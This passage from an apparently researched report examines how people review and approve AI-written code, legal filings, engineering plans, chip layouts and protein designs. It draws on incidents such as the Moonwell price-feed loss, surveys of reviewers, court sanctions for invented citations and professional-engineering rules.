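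Amazon does appear to have tightened its approvals. According to Canadian Occupational Safety, internal documents described a 90-day reset for about 335 of the most important retail systems, with extra approvals, more documentation and automated reliability checks. NDTV reports that engineers had to get two reviews before deploying a change. These rules reportedly applied to those systems whether or not an engineer had used AI, which is consistent with Amazon's statement that it had no new rule for AI-assisted work. The senior sign-off rule may have been a proposal that managers dropped or included in the reset, but outsiders can't tell.

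Both sides agree that serious outages occurred and that an AI tool played a part in at least one of them. Outsiders still can't tell whether a reviewer at Amazon approved faulty AI-written code without seeing the incident reports and the history of each change. Amazon has a formal process for writing such reports, called Correction of Error, but in this case it published only its conclusions. In the wiki incident, the engineer relied on the AI's answer in place of checking how the system worked, and the underlying mistake was in a document that people had failed to update.

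### The price error at Moonwell

Showing that human review of AI-written code failed requires proof that an AI wrote the faulty lines, a person approved them and a loss followed. People often cite the crypto lending project Moonwell as the clearest example.

On 15 February 2026, Moonwell activated a routine upgrade to its price feeds. It accepted several tokens as collateral, including cbETH, which was worth about 1.12 of the cryptocurrency ether. To get a dollar price for cbETH, the software should have multiplied 1.12 by the dollar price of ether. According to the project's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the price feed used only the 1.12. It therefore valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12.

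Automated traders immediately repaid small amounts of borrowers' debt and took their collateral, 1,096 cbETH in all, at the false price. This left the project with $1.78 million in loans that nobody would repay. Borrowers also lost money, a net total of about $2.68 million for roughly 181 people according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. MEXC says Moonwell planned to repay about $310,000 at once and the rest over 12 months.

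According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, a risk manager noticed the error within four minutes and limited further borrowing. But correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days, during which traders kept seizing collateral. Such delays give people time to stop a bad change before it takes effect, but here the bad change was already in effect and the delay held up its correction.

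The record of approval is unusually complete. Rekt reports that the change passed a human review, that GitHub's AI reviewer examined all four changed files and left four comments, and that 99.1% of the votes cast by token holders were in favour. None of these checks caught an error that made the price nearly 2,000 times too low. The trading specialist Mikko Ohtamaa pointed out that the project had tests, but none that checked whether a price was plausible. A rule rejecting any new price less than half the old one would have stopped the upgrade, and applying it would not have required understanding the code.

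It is much less clear that AI wrote the error. The change credited Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) lists the case as an AI incident, and its AI-generated summary says Claude co-authored the faulty code. Rekt also blames the AI, but its list of Claude's contributions omits the price setting and includes only better handling of negative prices, a way to avoid deploying the same component twice, and the removal of an unused import. A co-author credit applies to a whole set of changes and does not identify who wrote which line. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the security auditor who first blamed Claude later softened his criticism, saying that even senior developers could have made the same mistake.

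In the Moonwell case, people approved a change prepared with AI help, and an error in that change caused a loss. Claude did not prevent the error. It may have written the faulty setting, or it may have tidied the code around a setting that a person chose.

The contributor's pace may have mattered more than who wrote the line. Protos reports that the contributor's GitHub profile showed more than 1,000 commits in a week, or about one every ten minutes around the clock. Reviewing even a tenth of those carefully would have left colleagues little time for other work.

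### Other candidates

In April 2026 Anthropic published a post-mortem on two months of complaints about its coding tool, Claude Code. One of the three causes was a change it shipped on 26 March. Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying the change was meant to clear Claude's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so they would resume faster. A bug made the software keep clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude lost the record of why it was doing things and repeated itself, and Anthropic believes the bug also made some customers use up their allowances faster.

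Anthropic says that the change "made it past multiple human and automated code reviews", as well as unit tests. It attributes the bug to an interaction between three systems, and says that an unrelated experiment hid the symptoms from staff trying to reproduce them. InfoQ (2026) adds that employees used different versions of the product from customers, and that the bug appeared only in sessions that users had left and resumed. Closer reading of the code is unlikely to catch this kind of interaction failure. Anthropic's remedies mostly concern testing and release. More staff will use the public version, and the company will introduce some changes gradually.

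Stella Laurenzo, a user, had meanwhile analysed 6,852 of her own Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 actions, and concluded that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited to editing first. She could measure the product's behaviour without seeing the code that Anthropic's reviewers had approved. InfoQ notes that the post-mortem doesn't confirm everything in her report, but that the symptoms match closely.

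Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so it probably wrote at least part of the faulty change. But that inference rests on a company-wide average, which can't show who wrote a particular bug.

The Liquid Network theft would be a far more expensive example if an AI wrote the faulty fix. Blockstream attributed the theft to a flawed "AI-related" bug fix, which could also mean that an AI found the original bug and a person fixed it badly. The second reading is plausible. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that some outages in November 2026 came from patches that IT teams had rushed out for security flaws AI had uncovered, which suggests that AI can put reviewers under pressure even when it did not write the code they approve.

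None of these incidents meets all three conditions beyond doubt. This is weak evidence of how often such failures happen, because a company has to trace who or what wrote the faulty lines and then choose to publish the result. Amazon's experience in February and March is unlikely to encourage other companies to publish.

### Compared with code that people write

Code review was never a complete safeguard. When a well-known programmer stopped reading the code his AI agents wrote, Seemann (2026) first asked how anyone could then know it was correct. In *Releasing AI-generated software*, he says he then remembered that careful human inspection also misses errors, although some research ranks it among the more effective ways of catching them.

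Recent outages with no reported AI involvement have been at least as large as those that people blame on AI. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) describes the AWS disruption of October 2025, which began when automated processes interfered with each other and erased the network address of a major database service. In mid-November 2026, Microsoft's online office services went down worldwide for about a day, and the US Federal Aviation Administration halted all departing flights for over four hours. According to Roda in *When nobody checks the work*, nobody has linked either failure to AI, and both began with a routine change that caused a problem existing safeguards did not detect or contain.

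In its initial report, Microsoft traced its outage to a fix it had released in July, according to *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026). The fix contained a bug that made servers lock up under a particular kind of load, and it had been running worldwide for more than three months before that load occurred. Woodruff treats this as a failure of software that people wrote and reviewed in the old way. That may be right, but Microsoft's statement that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage does not necessarily rule out AI help with the July code.

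In the four months before the February error, Moonwell lost $1.7 million and $3.7 million to two other price-feed failures, according to Protos. Neither account involves AI-written code. The project evidently had trouble with price feeds before anyone blamed Claude, though three incidents are far too few to establish a rate.

A fair comparison of AI-written and human-written code needs the number of failures per change, or per thousand lines, for similar kinds of work. A count of incidents alone would mislead, just as a count of hacked projects that had passed an audit would. If AI writes 80% of a company's code and is as reliable as the company's engineers, about 80% of the faulty lines will be AI-written.

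The growing volume of code also complicates the comparison. In the study by Bodkin and colleagues, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. If each line were as likely as before to cause an incident, that contributor would cause nearly three times as many incidents. To keep the number of incidents constant, the failure rate per line would have to fall by about 65%. An executive could therefore be right that outages have increased while an engineer is also right that AI-written code is no worse than a colleague's.

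Companies already hold most of the data needed to estimate these rates. Bodkin and colleagues cite a proposal for AI developers to go back over their defects and record how severe each one was, how long it took to find, and how much human and automated review the code had received. If a company also recorded how much review a random sample of trouble-free changes had received, it could estimate whether reviewed changes fail less often and whether this differs for AI-written code. It would still have to account for reviewers giving more attention to the riskiest changes.

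## Surveys and interviews: what reviewers of AI-written code report

Review records show that somebody approved a change, but rarely why. To learn the reasons, researchers have to ask reviewers or read what they write online. Reviewers can describe their habits, reasons and workload reasonably well. They can't say how many defects they missed, because they learn of a missed defect only if it later causes trouble.

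### Why AI-written changes are harder to approve

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests. Participants answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and ones written mainly by AI. Of the 225 who responded to an open question about what made the AI-written ones harder to approve, 158 (70%) said they were harder and gave at least one reason.

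| Reason | Respondents, out of 158 |
|---|---|
| The AI lacked project context | 64 |
| Unclear intent, or doubt that the submitter understood the change | 47 |
| Nobody accountable to explain or maintain it | 47 |
| Code that looks right but is wrong | 46 |
| Needless complexity or duplication | 43 |
| Large or sprawling changes | 42 |
| Weak or misleading tests and explanations | 25 |
| Security, safety or legal concerns | 15 |

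The question was worded as if AI-written changes are harder to approve, so the 70% figure is probably too high. Rahman and colleagues use the answers only to learn people's reasons. Many of those reasons involve something the reviewer doesn't know about the change. Fewer than a third of the 158 mentioned code that looks right but is wrong.

Reviewers also said they wanted different evidence for AI-written changes. For changes written by people, 41% said that tests of the risky behaviour most often persuaded them to approve, and 29% relied on reasoning through the critical cases themselves. For AI-written changes, 24% relied on tests and 55% on their own reasoning. Some respondents said that AI-written tests can be superficial, and a test can also repeat the code's mistake. If they were unsure about one part of a change and had no time to check it, 19% would block a person's change and 44%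 would block an AI's.

Reviewers who distrust the tests and reason through the code instead are being cautious, but they are relying more on a skill that experiments have found to be unreliable. Kaufman and Murali found that the programmers they tested recognized only about half of the incorrect assertions they saw. These reviewers may therefore feel safer without catching more errors.

About half of the respondents applied the same standard of evidence to AI-written and human-written changes, and 35% initially trusted the AI-written ones at least as much.

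### Reconstructing what the author meant

To decide whether code is correct, a reviewer has to know what it does and what it should do. The code shows only what it does. Suppose a change makes an online shop retry a failed card payment three times instead of five. Even if the code does this perfectly, the reviewer can't tell from it whether three is right. A colleague who wrote the change might explain that the bank now charges a fee for the fourth attempt, and the reviewer could confirm that with the bank.

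An AI agent may have chosen the number three because it is common in similar code, and the person who submitted the change may never have noticed the choice. The reviewer can ask the agent, but its answer may be only another plausible guess. In the survey, 71% said they would ask a human author to clarify complicated logic, but only 50% would ask the person who had prompted an AI. Otherwise, the reviewer has to work out the intention from the original request, the project's history and the surrounding code. *AI verification bottleneck*, an article from the security firm SRLabs, describes reviewers spending time on this before they can assess whether a change is safe.

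If a reviewer infers the intention behind new code from the code itself, the code will always seem to match it. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues had the requirements in writing. Without them, a reviewer of the code that ignored refunds could easily have concluded that the total was supposed to exclude refunds.

Sometimes the developer had no settled intention for a reviewer to recover. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents and found that an agent can turn a vague request into a lot of plausible code before the developer has decided what they want. Agents also lack knowledge that nobody wrote down. One interviewee said he could ask a colleague why some code looked the way it did, but the model could not.

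A careful submitter can prevent much of this. When respondents chose what they most wanted to receive with an AI-written change, 48% chose a clear statement of its intent and constraints, 38% a test or a minimal reproduction of the problem, 36% a summary of which parts the AI had generated, and 34% a statement that the submitter could explain and maintain the change. Only 13% chose a named maintainer, so a name alone seems to reassure few people.

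### Volume, polish and suspicion

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied what practitioners say publicly, using a sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit threads from 2025 and 2026. They used an AI model to label the arguments, then worked out largely by hand which factors people thought affected which others. The resulting map of beliefs has 26 factors and 67 links between them. The sample over-represents enthusiastic early adopters and companies with something to sell, and some of the texts may be AI-written.

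According to these accounts, when the intent behind the code is lost, the review takes longer, even a diligent reviewer has no standard for judging the code, and the work becomes dispiriting. One person wrote that "reviewing 5k lines of AI-generated code after the fact is miserable."

Reviewers skim when they have a lot of code to review. A team can spend more of its time on review, but practitioners say that this tires them and makes them less willing to do it well, so some of the extra time is wasted. They also report being less careful with code that looks clean and conventional. Suspicious reviewers read more closely and find more problems, but they take longer, and a team with a growing queue has less time for this even though it needs it more.

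### Deciding which changes deserve attention

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the same survey, examines how reviewers choose what to review when they can't read everything. Since AI-written pull requests became common, 78% of respondents had seen an increase in the number needing review. Before starting on an AI-written change, 67% wanted it to pass its automated tests and 57% wanted a clear description. The most common reason to postpone or skip one was a vague, generic AI-written description (65%), followed by missing tests for new behaviour and a very large change that hadn't been divided up (both 51%). Only 19% applied the same criteria for starting a review whoever had written the code.

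Passing the tests was often not enough for respondents to accept a change. The survey asked how likely they were to accept one that had passed if they were given no further explanation. For simple cleanup, 86% were likely to accept a person's change and 74% an AI's. For refactoring, which reorganizes code without altering what it does (something tests can't fully confirm), the figures were 52% and 20%. For security-sensitive code, they were 8% and 5%. The AI question always came second and mentioned human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat these gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

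Respondents judged unfamiliar contributors mainly by how they behaved during the review. A professional response to initial feedback strongly influenced 82% of respondents, while an active GitHub profile strongly influenced 23%. AI has made fluent descriptions easy to produce, so they are no longer much evidence of effort or understanding. Answering a reviewer's specific question is harder to fake, though a contributor can also paste the question into a chatbot.

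The paper calls the missing explanation, testing and ownership "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to supply whatever the submitter left out. Many respondents resented this extra work and offered less mentoring when they saw little human effort behind a change. About a quarter of those who described how their communication had changed said there was little difference, or that review went smoothly, when a trusted person took responsibility for the AI's work.

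### How comprehension debt builds up

When reviewers approve code that nobody understands, the team takes on comprehension debt. Lyu and colleagues traced how this happens by interviewing people at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveying 80 people who build AI agents.

The debt starts when agents write more code than people can read. One interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up. The code can also be hard to follow, because agents tend to add new conditions to long functions instead of reorganizing them, and they sometimes leave the old version beside the new one. The team moves on because the code works, and the problems appear later, when somebody has to repair or extend it.

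For example, a team that merges 10,000 lines a week and properly understands 4,000 of them would have more than 300,000 unfamiliar lines after a year, unless it deleted or rewrote some.

Teams often know they are releasing AI-written code they don't fully understand. "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," said one interviewee, who felt he had to keep moving anyway. The benefit of releasing the code is immediate, while the harm is uncertain and may fall on somebody else. Releasing it is sometimes sensible, as with a prototype that the team will throw away next month, but it is much riskier with a payment system that has to last ten years.

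Agarwal and colleagues add that the debt can compound, because a reviewer who does a shallow review understands the system less well and finds the next change harder to judge. This is a hypothesis drawn from what practitioners write, but it fits Shen and Tamkin's finding that developers learned less about a library when AI could write their code.

Lyu and colleagues describe two responses. Some developers have an AI agent find and fix the bug, then rerun the existing tests. In the survey, 54% rated this effective. This approach keeps the software running but leaves the debt in place, and the tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to check.

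The other idea is to treat the code as disposable. The team keeps the specification, tests and supporting infrastructure, and has an AI regenerate the program when needed. People would then have to understand the specification and tests instead of the code. This idea got a better rating, 67%, though the paper presents it as emerging. Most of the paper's other recommendations, such as enforcing safety limits outside the agent's instructions (81%), rated higher than both.

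Interviewees also suggested preventing the debt by checking the intention earlier, making a person accountable, and showing reviewers a summary of what a change means. All 20 interviewees build or ship agents, and 15 worked at large technology companies. They have reasons to be optimistic about AI-written code, so their admissions that they don't understand it are more credible.

### Polls on unchecked code and outages

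Larger polls give an idea of how widespread these problems might be, but companies that sell remedies paid for most of these polls. The polls include New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), Qodo's *The AI Coding Paradox* and the Undo poll that Stokel-Walker reported. TechNews' *明知有漏洞照樣上線！* (2026) covers a poll by Checkmarx, ITPro's *Enterprises are shipping huge volumes of untested AI-generated code* covers one by Tricentis, and LeadDev's *You can’t verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) covers one by Sonar.

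| Sponsor and what it sells | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Undo, debugging tools | 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies, July–August 2026 | 81% had an AI-linked incident or outage in six months |
| Qodo, code review tools | 500 US IT engineers and engineering leaders, 2026 | 89% of organisations had an AI-related production incident |
| New Relic, monitoring tools | Technology leaders, 2026 | 78% report more incidents; 62% say teams ship AI code without line-by-line checks |
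| Checkmarx, security tools | 2,350 respondents, published June 2026 | 30% admit shipping code they know has weaknesses |
| Tricentis, testing tools | Organisations, 2026 | 32% knowingly ship untested code |
| Sonar, code-checking tools | More than 1,100 developers, reported March 2026 | 96% don't fully trust AI code; 48% take the steps needed to verify it before committing |

The incident figures are weak evidence of how often AI-written code fails, because even a low failure rate can produce alarming figures. If every company in the Undo poll merged 1,000 AI-written changes a month and one change in 3,600 caused an incident, about 81% of the companies would have at least one incident within six months.

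The figures on unchecked code describe different practices. A team can skip line-by-line reading and still test thoroughly, so New Relic's 62% doesn't conflict with *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026), which reports that manual checks still control what reaches production. The Checkmarx respondents knowingly released code with a weakness they had found. In the Tricentis poll, organisations mainly blamed pressure from leaders to put speed before quality. A better explanation of the code wouldn't remove that pressure, just as a better understanding of CDOs wouldn't have given Moody's analysts more time.

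New Relic also found that most leaders rated AI-written code higher than human-written code at review, even though 78% reported more incidents. Reviewers could be missing flaws because the code looks polished, or there could be more incidents because there is more code of the same quality.

The poll results also differ on effort. According to DIGIT, 38% of the developers in the Sonar poll said AI-written code took more effort to review than a colleague's, far below the 70% in the survey by Rahman and colleagues. Sonar asked about effort, while Rahman and colleagues asked what made approval more difficult, which encouraged people to name a problem.

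### Comparing what people say with what they do

Reviewers' complaints about workload are consistent with the measurements. *AI is writing your code faster than anyone can check it* (Albee, 2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers in which AI tools raised code output by 741% but software releases by only 20%. In the Undo poll, 79% of leaders said their release cycles were no faster than before AI. Reports of skimming also fit the fall in review comments that Bodkin and colleagues measured.

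Reviewers' claims that they are stricter with AI-written code are harder to confirm. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes. But in the 385-person experiment described earlier, an AI label had no clear effect on acceptance. In an older study, 37 students accepted machine-labelled changes slightly less often. Reviewers may overstate their strictness, or they may be reacting to things a label leaves out, such as a submitter who can't answer questions.

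In GitHub data, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human-written rate of about 14% by early 2026, which may reflect growing caution. But for 40% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

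Self-reports are least reliable about performance. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* describes an early-2025 trial by METR in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The tools in that trial are long out of date, but the result shows that people can misjudge even their own working time. Missed defects are harder to notice than lost time, and in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most reviewers who failed to fix silent defects were confident in the code. A company that plants test defects could also ask reviewers how confident they are in each approval, and check whether they miss fewer defects when they are more confident.

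## AI-written legal documents and engineering designs: court records, professional rules and physical tests

Lawyers and licensed engineers can lose the right to practise over a document they should not have signed, which is rarely true of people who approve software. Both professions had rules for what a signature means long before AI could draft briefs or plans, and courts and ethics boards now apply those rules to AI-written work. For some other designs, such as radio chips and proteins, approval depends mostly on laboratory measurements, and nobody has to explain why the design works.

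### Court filings that cite invented cases

In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware ruled on a 2025 brief that cited legal authorities an AI had made up. The judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third was local counsel, a lawyer licensed in the state who works with an outside team on its filings there. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

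The first prominent case of this kind, Mata v. Avianca, left a fuller record of how the checking failed. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a response. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca read it for style and flow but didn't look up the cases. Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find several of them, and the judge ordered copies. Schwartz used ChatGPT again to generate text for the invented opinions, and LoDuca filed that too. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that the lawyers had failed to check the cases and had stood by them after the court questioned them.

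LoDuca and the Delaware local counsel had both relied on a colleague's work, as lawyers routinely do. Each court held the lawyer before it responsible for that work, though only LoDuca had to pay.

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, to the best of his knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, and its factual claims have evidence or are likely to get it. He is mostly certifying that he followed a procedure, so a lawyer who checks properly and turns out to be wrong has not broken the rule. Some courts have since specified part of the inquiry. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new state rule that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

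The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their particular tool can and can't do, though they don't have to be experts. They must check its output as closely as the tool and the task require, and they may not leave professional judgment to it. They also have to protect clients' confidential information, supervise colleagues who use AI, and charge hourly clients only for time spent. The opinion is guidance, and states and courts set the binding rules.

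The number of known violations has grown quickly. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions in which somebody relied on material an AI made up. In late December 2025 it had about 712 decisions, some 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. That is an average of about five new entries a day, though some may be older decisions that Charlotin found late. The list includes cases where people represented themselves and omits errors nobody caught, so it can't show what share of AI-drafted filings contain false citations.

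Court records show that many signers don't check whether the cases they cite exist. Anyone with access to a legal database can do this in a minute or two, without understanding the argument. Checking that a real case supports the point is slower. If it took 20 minutes per case, a brief with 30 citations would need ten hours. Specialised research tools reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found false or unsupported answers at rates of 17% to 33% in such tools, although the tests date from 2024 and current tools are probably better.

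Penalties can be much heavier than in Delaware. A federal judge in New York ended a case over one lawyer's false citations, and in October 2026 ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Ending a case also hurts the client, who usually cannot check the citations.

### Contracts, which no judge reads at signing

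The opposing lawyer and the judge both have reason to check the citations in a court filing. The lawyer gains by exposing a false one, and the judge has to rule on the argument it supports. The first readers of a contract, however, usually want the deal to go through. The other side's lawyer may read it carefully, but mainly for clauses that would hurt their own client rather than the drafter's.

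A party's signature on a contract is also weak evidence that the party understood it. Under US and English law, a signed contract generally binds signers whether or not they read it, except in cases of fraud or something similarly serious.

One of the most expensive mistakes of this kind involved no AI. In 2008 General Motors was paying off a financing deal of about $300 million with JPMorgan, and GM's lawyers prepared the forms to release the bank's claim on the collateral. By mistake, they also listed the filing that protected a separate $1.5 billion loan. The bank and its own lawyers reviewed and approved the drafts without noticing the error, which they could have found in minutes by looking up the extra filing number. Nobody noticed it until after GM went bankrupt in 2009. JPMorgan argued that it had never meant to release the larger claim, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that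 the release was effective because the bank had authorised the filing.

That error came to light within a year only because GM collapsed. A badly drafted limit on damages in a ten-year supply contract might not matter until something goes wrong in year eight. By then the drafter may have changed jobs, and the time limit for suing may have passed. This delay also makes it hard to judge AI drafting by its results, because hardly anyone will still be using a 2026 model by the time disputes show how reliable its contracts were.

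Two comparisons from 2025 scored legal work as soon as it was done. In February, the testing company Vals AI published results for lawyers and AI tools on the same legal tasks. In redlining, where a reviewer marks up a contract with changes, lawyers scored 79.7% and the best AI tool scored 65%. In September, the research group LegalBenchmarks.ai published a comparison on 30 drafting tasks. Evaluators judged 57% of the lawyers' first drafts reliable, compared with 73% for the best AI tool.

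The AI figures are out of date, but the lawyers' figures are still useful. If more than four in ten drafts by lawyers fell short, a company should compare AI drafts with ordinary human work rather than with a perfect contract. Neither study measured how many errors lawyers catch when approving AI drafts, which is what clients most need to know.

Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts may not need to read them all if she has tested the tool on a smaller set, read those contracts in full and found the summaries accurate. This is sensible, but a small test leaves considerable uncertainty. If she checks 20 summaries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). She would need about 300 error-free summaries to bring that limit down to 1%. Even then, the result would apply only to similar contracts, and summaries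 of unusual contracts are the most likely to be wrong.

### The duty behind an engineer's seal

In the United States, many kinds of plans need the seal of a licensed professional engineer before anyone may build from them. According to *What is the PE Sign/Stamp Process?*, a guide from the National Society of Professional Engineers, the seal protects public safety, shows that the signer was in responsible charge of the work, and may help a company if someone later challenges the design.

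"Responsible charge" means direct control and personal supervision of the engineering work. According to NSPE's *Responsible Charge*, the engineer must take an active part from conception to completion, and must either make the engineering decisions personally or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings without having been involved in the design is not enough, however good the review. A lawyer, by contrast, can properly sign a brief that somebody else wrote if he checks it well.

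The collapse of two hotel walkways in Kansas City in 1981, which killed 114 people, shows why the engineering profession is strict. In the original design, both walkways hung from the same long rods. During construction, the steel fabricator proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one, a change that doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineering firm approved the revised drawings, but nobody calculated whether the connections could bear the load. The two engineers responsible lost their Missouri licences.

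NSPE's ethics board has applied the rule to AI in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, a case about an unnamed environmental engineer. The engineer, whose mentor had just retired, used AI to draft a report on a pollutant and a set of plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. He checked the report's key facts against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

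The board accepted the engineer's review of the report, though it criticised him for uploading the client's private data to the AI and leaving out technical citations. It found that sealing the plans was unethical because he had not kept responsible charge of the tool and its output. The board said that AI-written technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as a person's, and that an engineer should treat the AI much like an intern. He should set guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenge the AI's output, and accept it only once he understands it and it meets his own and the profession's standards. The board concluded that the engineer had no general duty to tell the client he had used AI, though it recommended considering disclosure when AI plays a large part.

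Other bodies take much the same position. In *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), North Carolina's licensing board for engineers and surveyors requires licensees who use AI to keep responsible charge over all aspects of the work. NCSEA's *Professional Practice*, which gives guidance to structural engineers, adds that AI doesn't change their legal responsibilities and that they must validate all outputs, whether from AI, interns or software.

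The comparison with an intern is imperfect. An intern can explain why he moved a beam, and after a year his supervisor knows what kinds of mistake he makes. An AI's explanation may be a plausible guess, and the firm may replace the model before anyone has learned what mistakes it tends to make. It is also unclear what taking part "from conception to completion" means if an AI produces 500 layouts in an afternoon and the engineer picks one. The engineer can set the loads, materials and safety margins beforehand and check the chosen layout with an independent calculation. That seems consistent with the rule's purpose, but the ethics board did not have to decide such a case.

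### Radio chips that people cannot explain

Researchers at Princeton University have used AI to design radio-frequency chips, which send and receive signals in phones and car radars. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," their leader, Kaushik Sengupta, said in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. One amplifier's layout reminded him of a QR code. The prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency, according to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, which summarises an article by Sengupta.

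Engineers normally build such circuits from shapes whose behaviour they know, such as coils and straight lines. In the Princeton method, the metal can form almost any pattern on a grid. A neural network trained on physics simulations quickly predicts how a pattern will affect signals at each frequency, and a search program tries patterns until one meets the target. The engineers can then simulate that pattern in full, have it made and measure it. They know the physics that governs the chip but have no short explanation of why this pattern works and a similar one doesn't.

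For some of these parts, measurement makes up for most of what reviewers don't understand about the design. Passive structures such as antennas, filters and signal splitters are linear in ordinary use, meaning that doubling the input doubles the output, and two signals together produce the sum of what each would produce alone. An engineer who measures the response at closely spaced frequencies can therefore calculate the response to any signal in that range. Software isn't linear in this way, so a program that handles a payment of $99 correctly may fail at $100. Amplifiers fall in between, because they stop being linear at high power and so need more tests than passive structures.

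Measuring a new chip on a bench doesn't show how long it will last. Chipmakers commonly estimate its lifetime by running samples at about 125°C for 1,000 hours, since heat speeds up many kinds of wear. Under typical assumptions, this equals about nine years at 55°C. If all 231 chips in such a test survive, up to 1.3% of the chips in production could still fail within those nine years.

The nine-year figure also assumes that the chips wear out in familiar ways. An irregular pattern might have narrow points where current concentrates and the metal degrades faster than the formula predicts. Someone has to think of this possibility before they can test for it, so it is more important for an approver to know how a design might fail than why it works.

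### Proteins that bind their targets

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins designed with its general-purpose models could bind to five target proteins. 羅 (2026), in *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號*, describes the main experiment, in which researchers gave GPT-6.2 the three-dimensional structure of each target and marked where the new protein should attach. The model wrote programs that designed the shapes of small proteins. A specialised model then supplied the sequences of amino acids (a protein's building blocks), and others helped choose the candidates. OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 candidates, and 35 of them (10.9%) showed signs of binding.

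A protein laboratory can discard the 89% of designs that fail because a test identifies them. A law firm whose contracts failed at the same rate would have to close, because its clients couldn't tell which 11% were sound. The laboratory's approach works as long as the test is more reliable than the designs. Suppose the test wrongly signals binding for 1% of proteins that don't bind. About three of the 35 hits would then be false. This would matter little for the target IL-17A, which had 18 hits, but TrkA had only one, and it could be one of the false ones.

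The success rate also depended heavily on the target protein. When GPT-6.2 wrote new sequences for existing binding proteins, 75 of 88 designs bound MDM2 but only 8 of 59 bound PD-1. An approver therefore can't assume that a model that did well on one target will do well on another.

Anthropic reported a higher overall rate for its Claude models in August 2026. Two outside laboratories made Claude's designs exactly as delivered, and 354 of 1,320 (27%) bound their targets. The two companies' rates aren't directly comparable, because the targets differed and Claude chose its own binding sites and ran existing protein-design software. Of the designs Claude ranked first for each target, 49% bound. The ranking was therefore informative, but not accurate enough to replace laboratory testing.

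Binding is only the first thing a medicine has to do. 羅 notes that OpenAI's experiment did not establish whether the proteins avoid binding to other things, stay stable, have the intended biological effect, or are safe and effective as treatments. Commenting on Claude's designs, the protein-testing company Adaptyv Bio called Claude at least expert-level at running protein-design tools but said AI could not yet cure all diseases.

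An antibody can bind to its target as intended and still cause serious harm, as a 2006 drug trial in London showed. Monkeys had tolerated far larger doses of the antibody, TGN1412, but the six healthy volunteers who received it had a violent immune reaction within hours, and several of their organs began to fail. All six survived. The harm came from how human immune cells responded to the binding, which neither the binding test nor the animal tests had revealed.

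Regulators have long approved many medicines on the basis of tests, without knowing exactly how the medicines work. They require a long series of tests, first on cells and animals, then on small and later large groups of people. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, that side effect could still affect one person in 1,000, so regulators keep collecting reports after the drug is on sale. Long-term effects take even longer to find, because researchers can't speed up the process in patients the way a laboratory can age a chip by heating it.

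### What Article 14 covers

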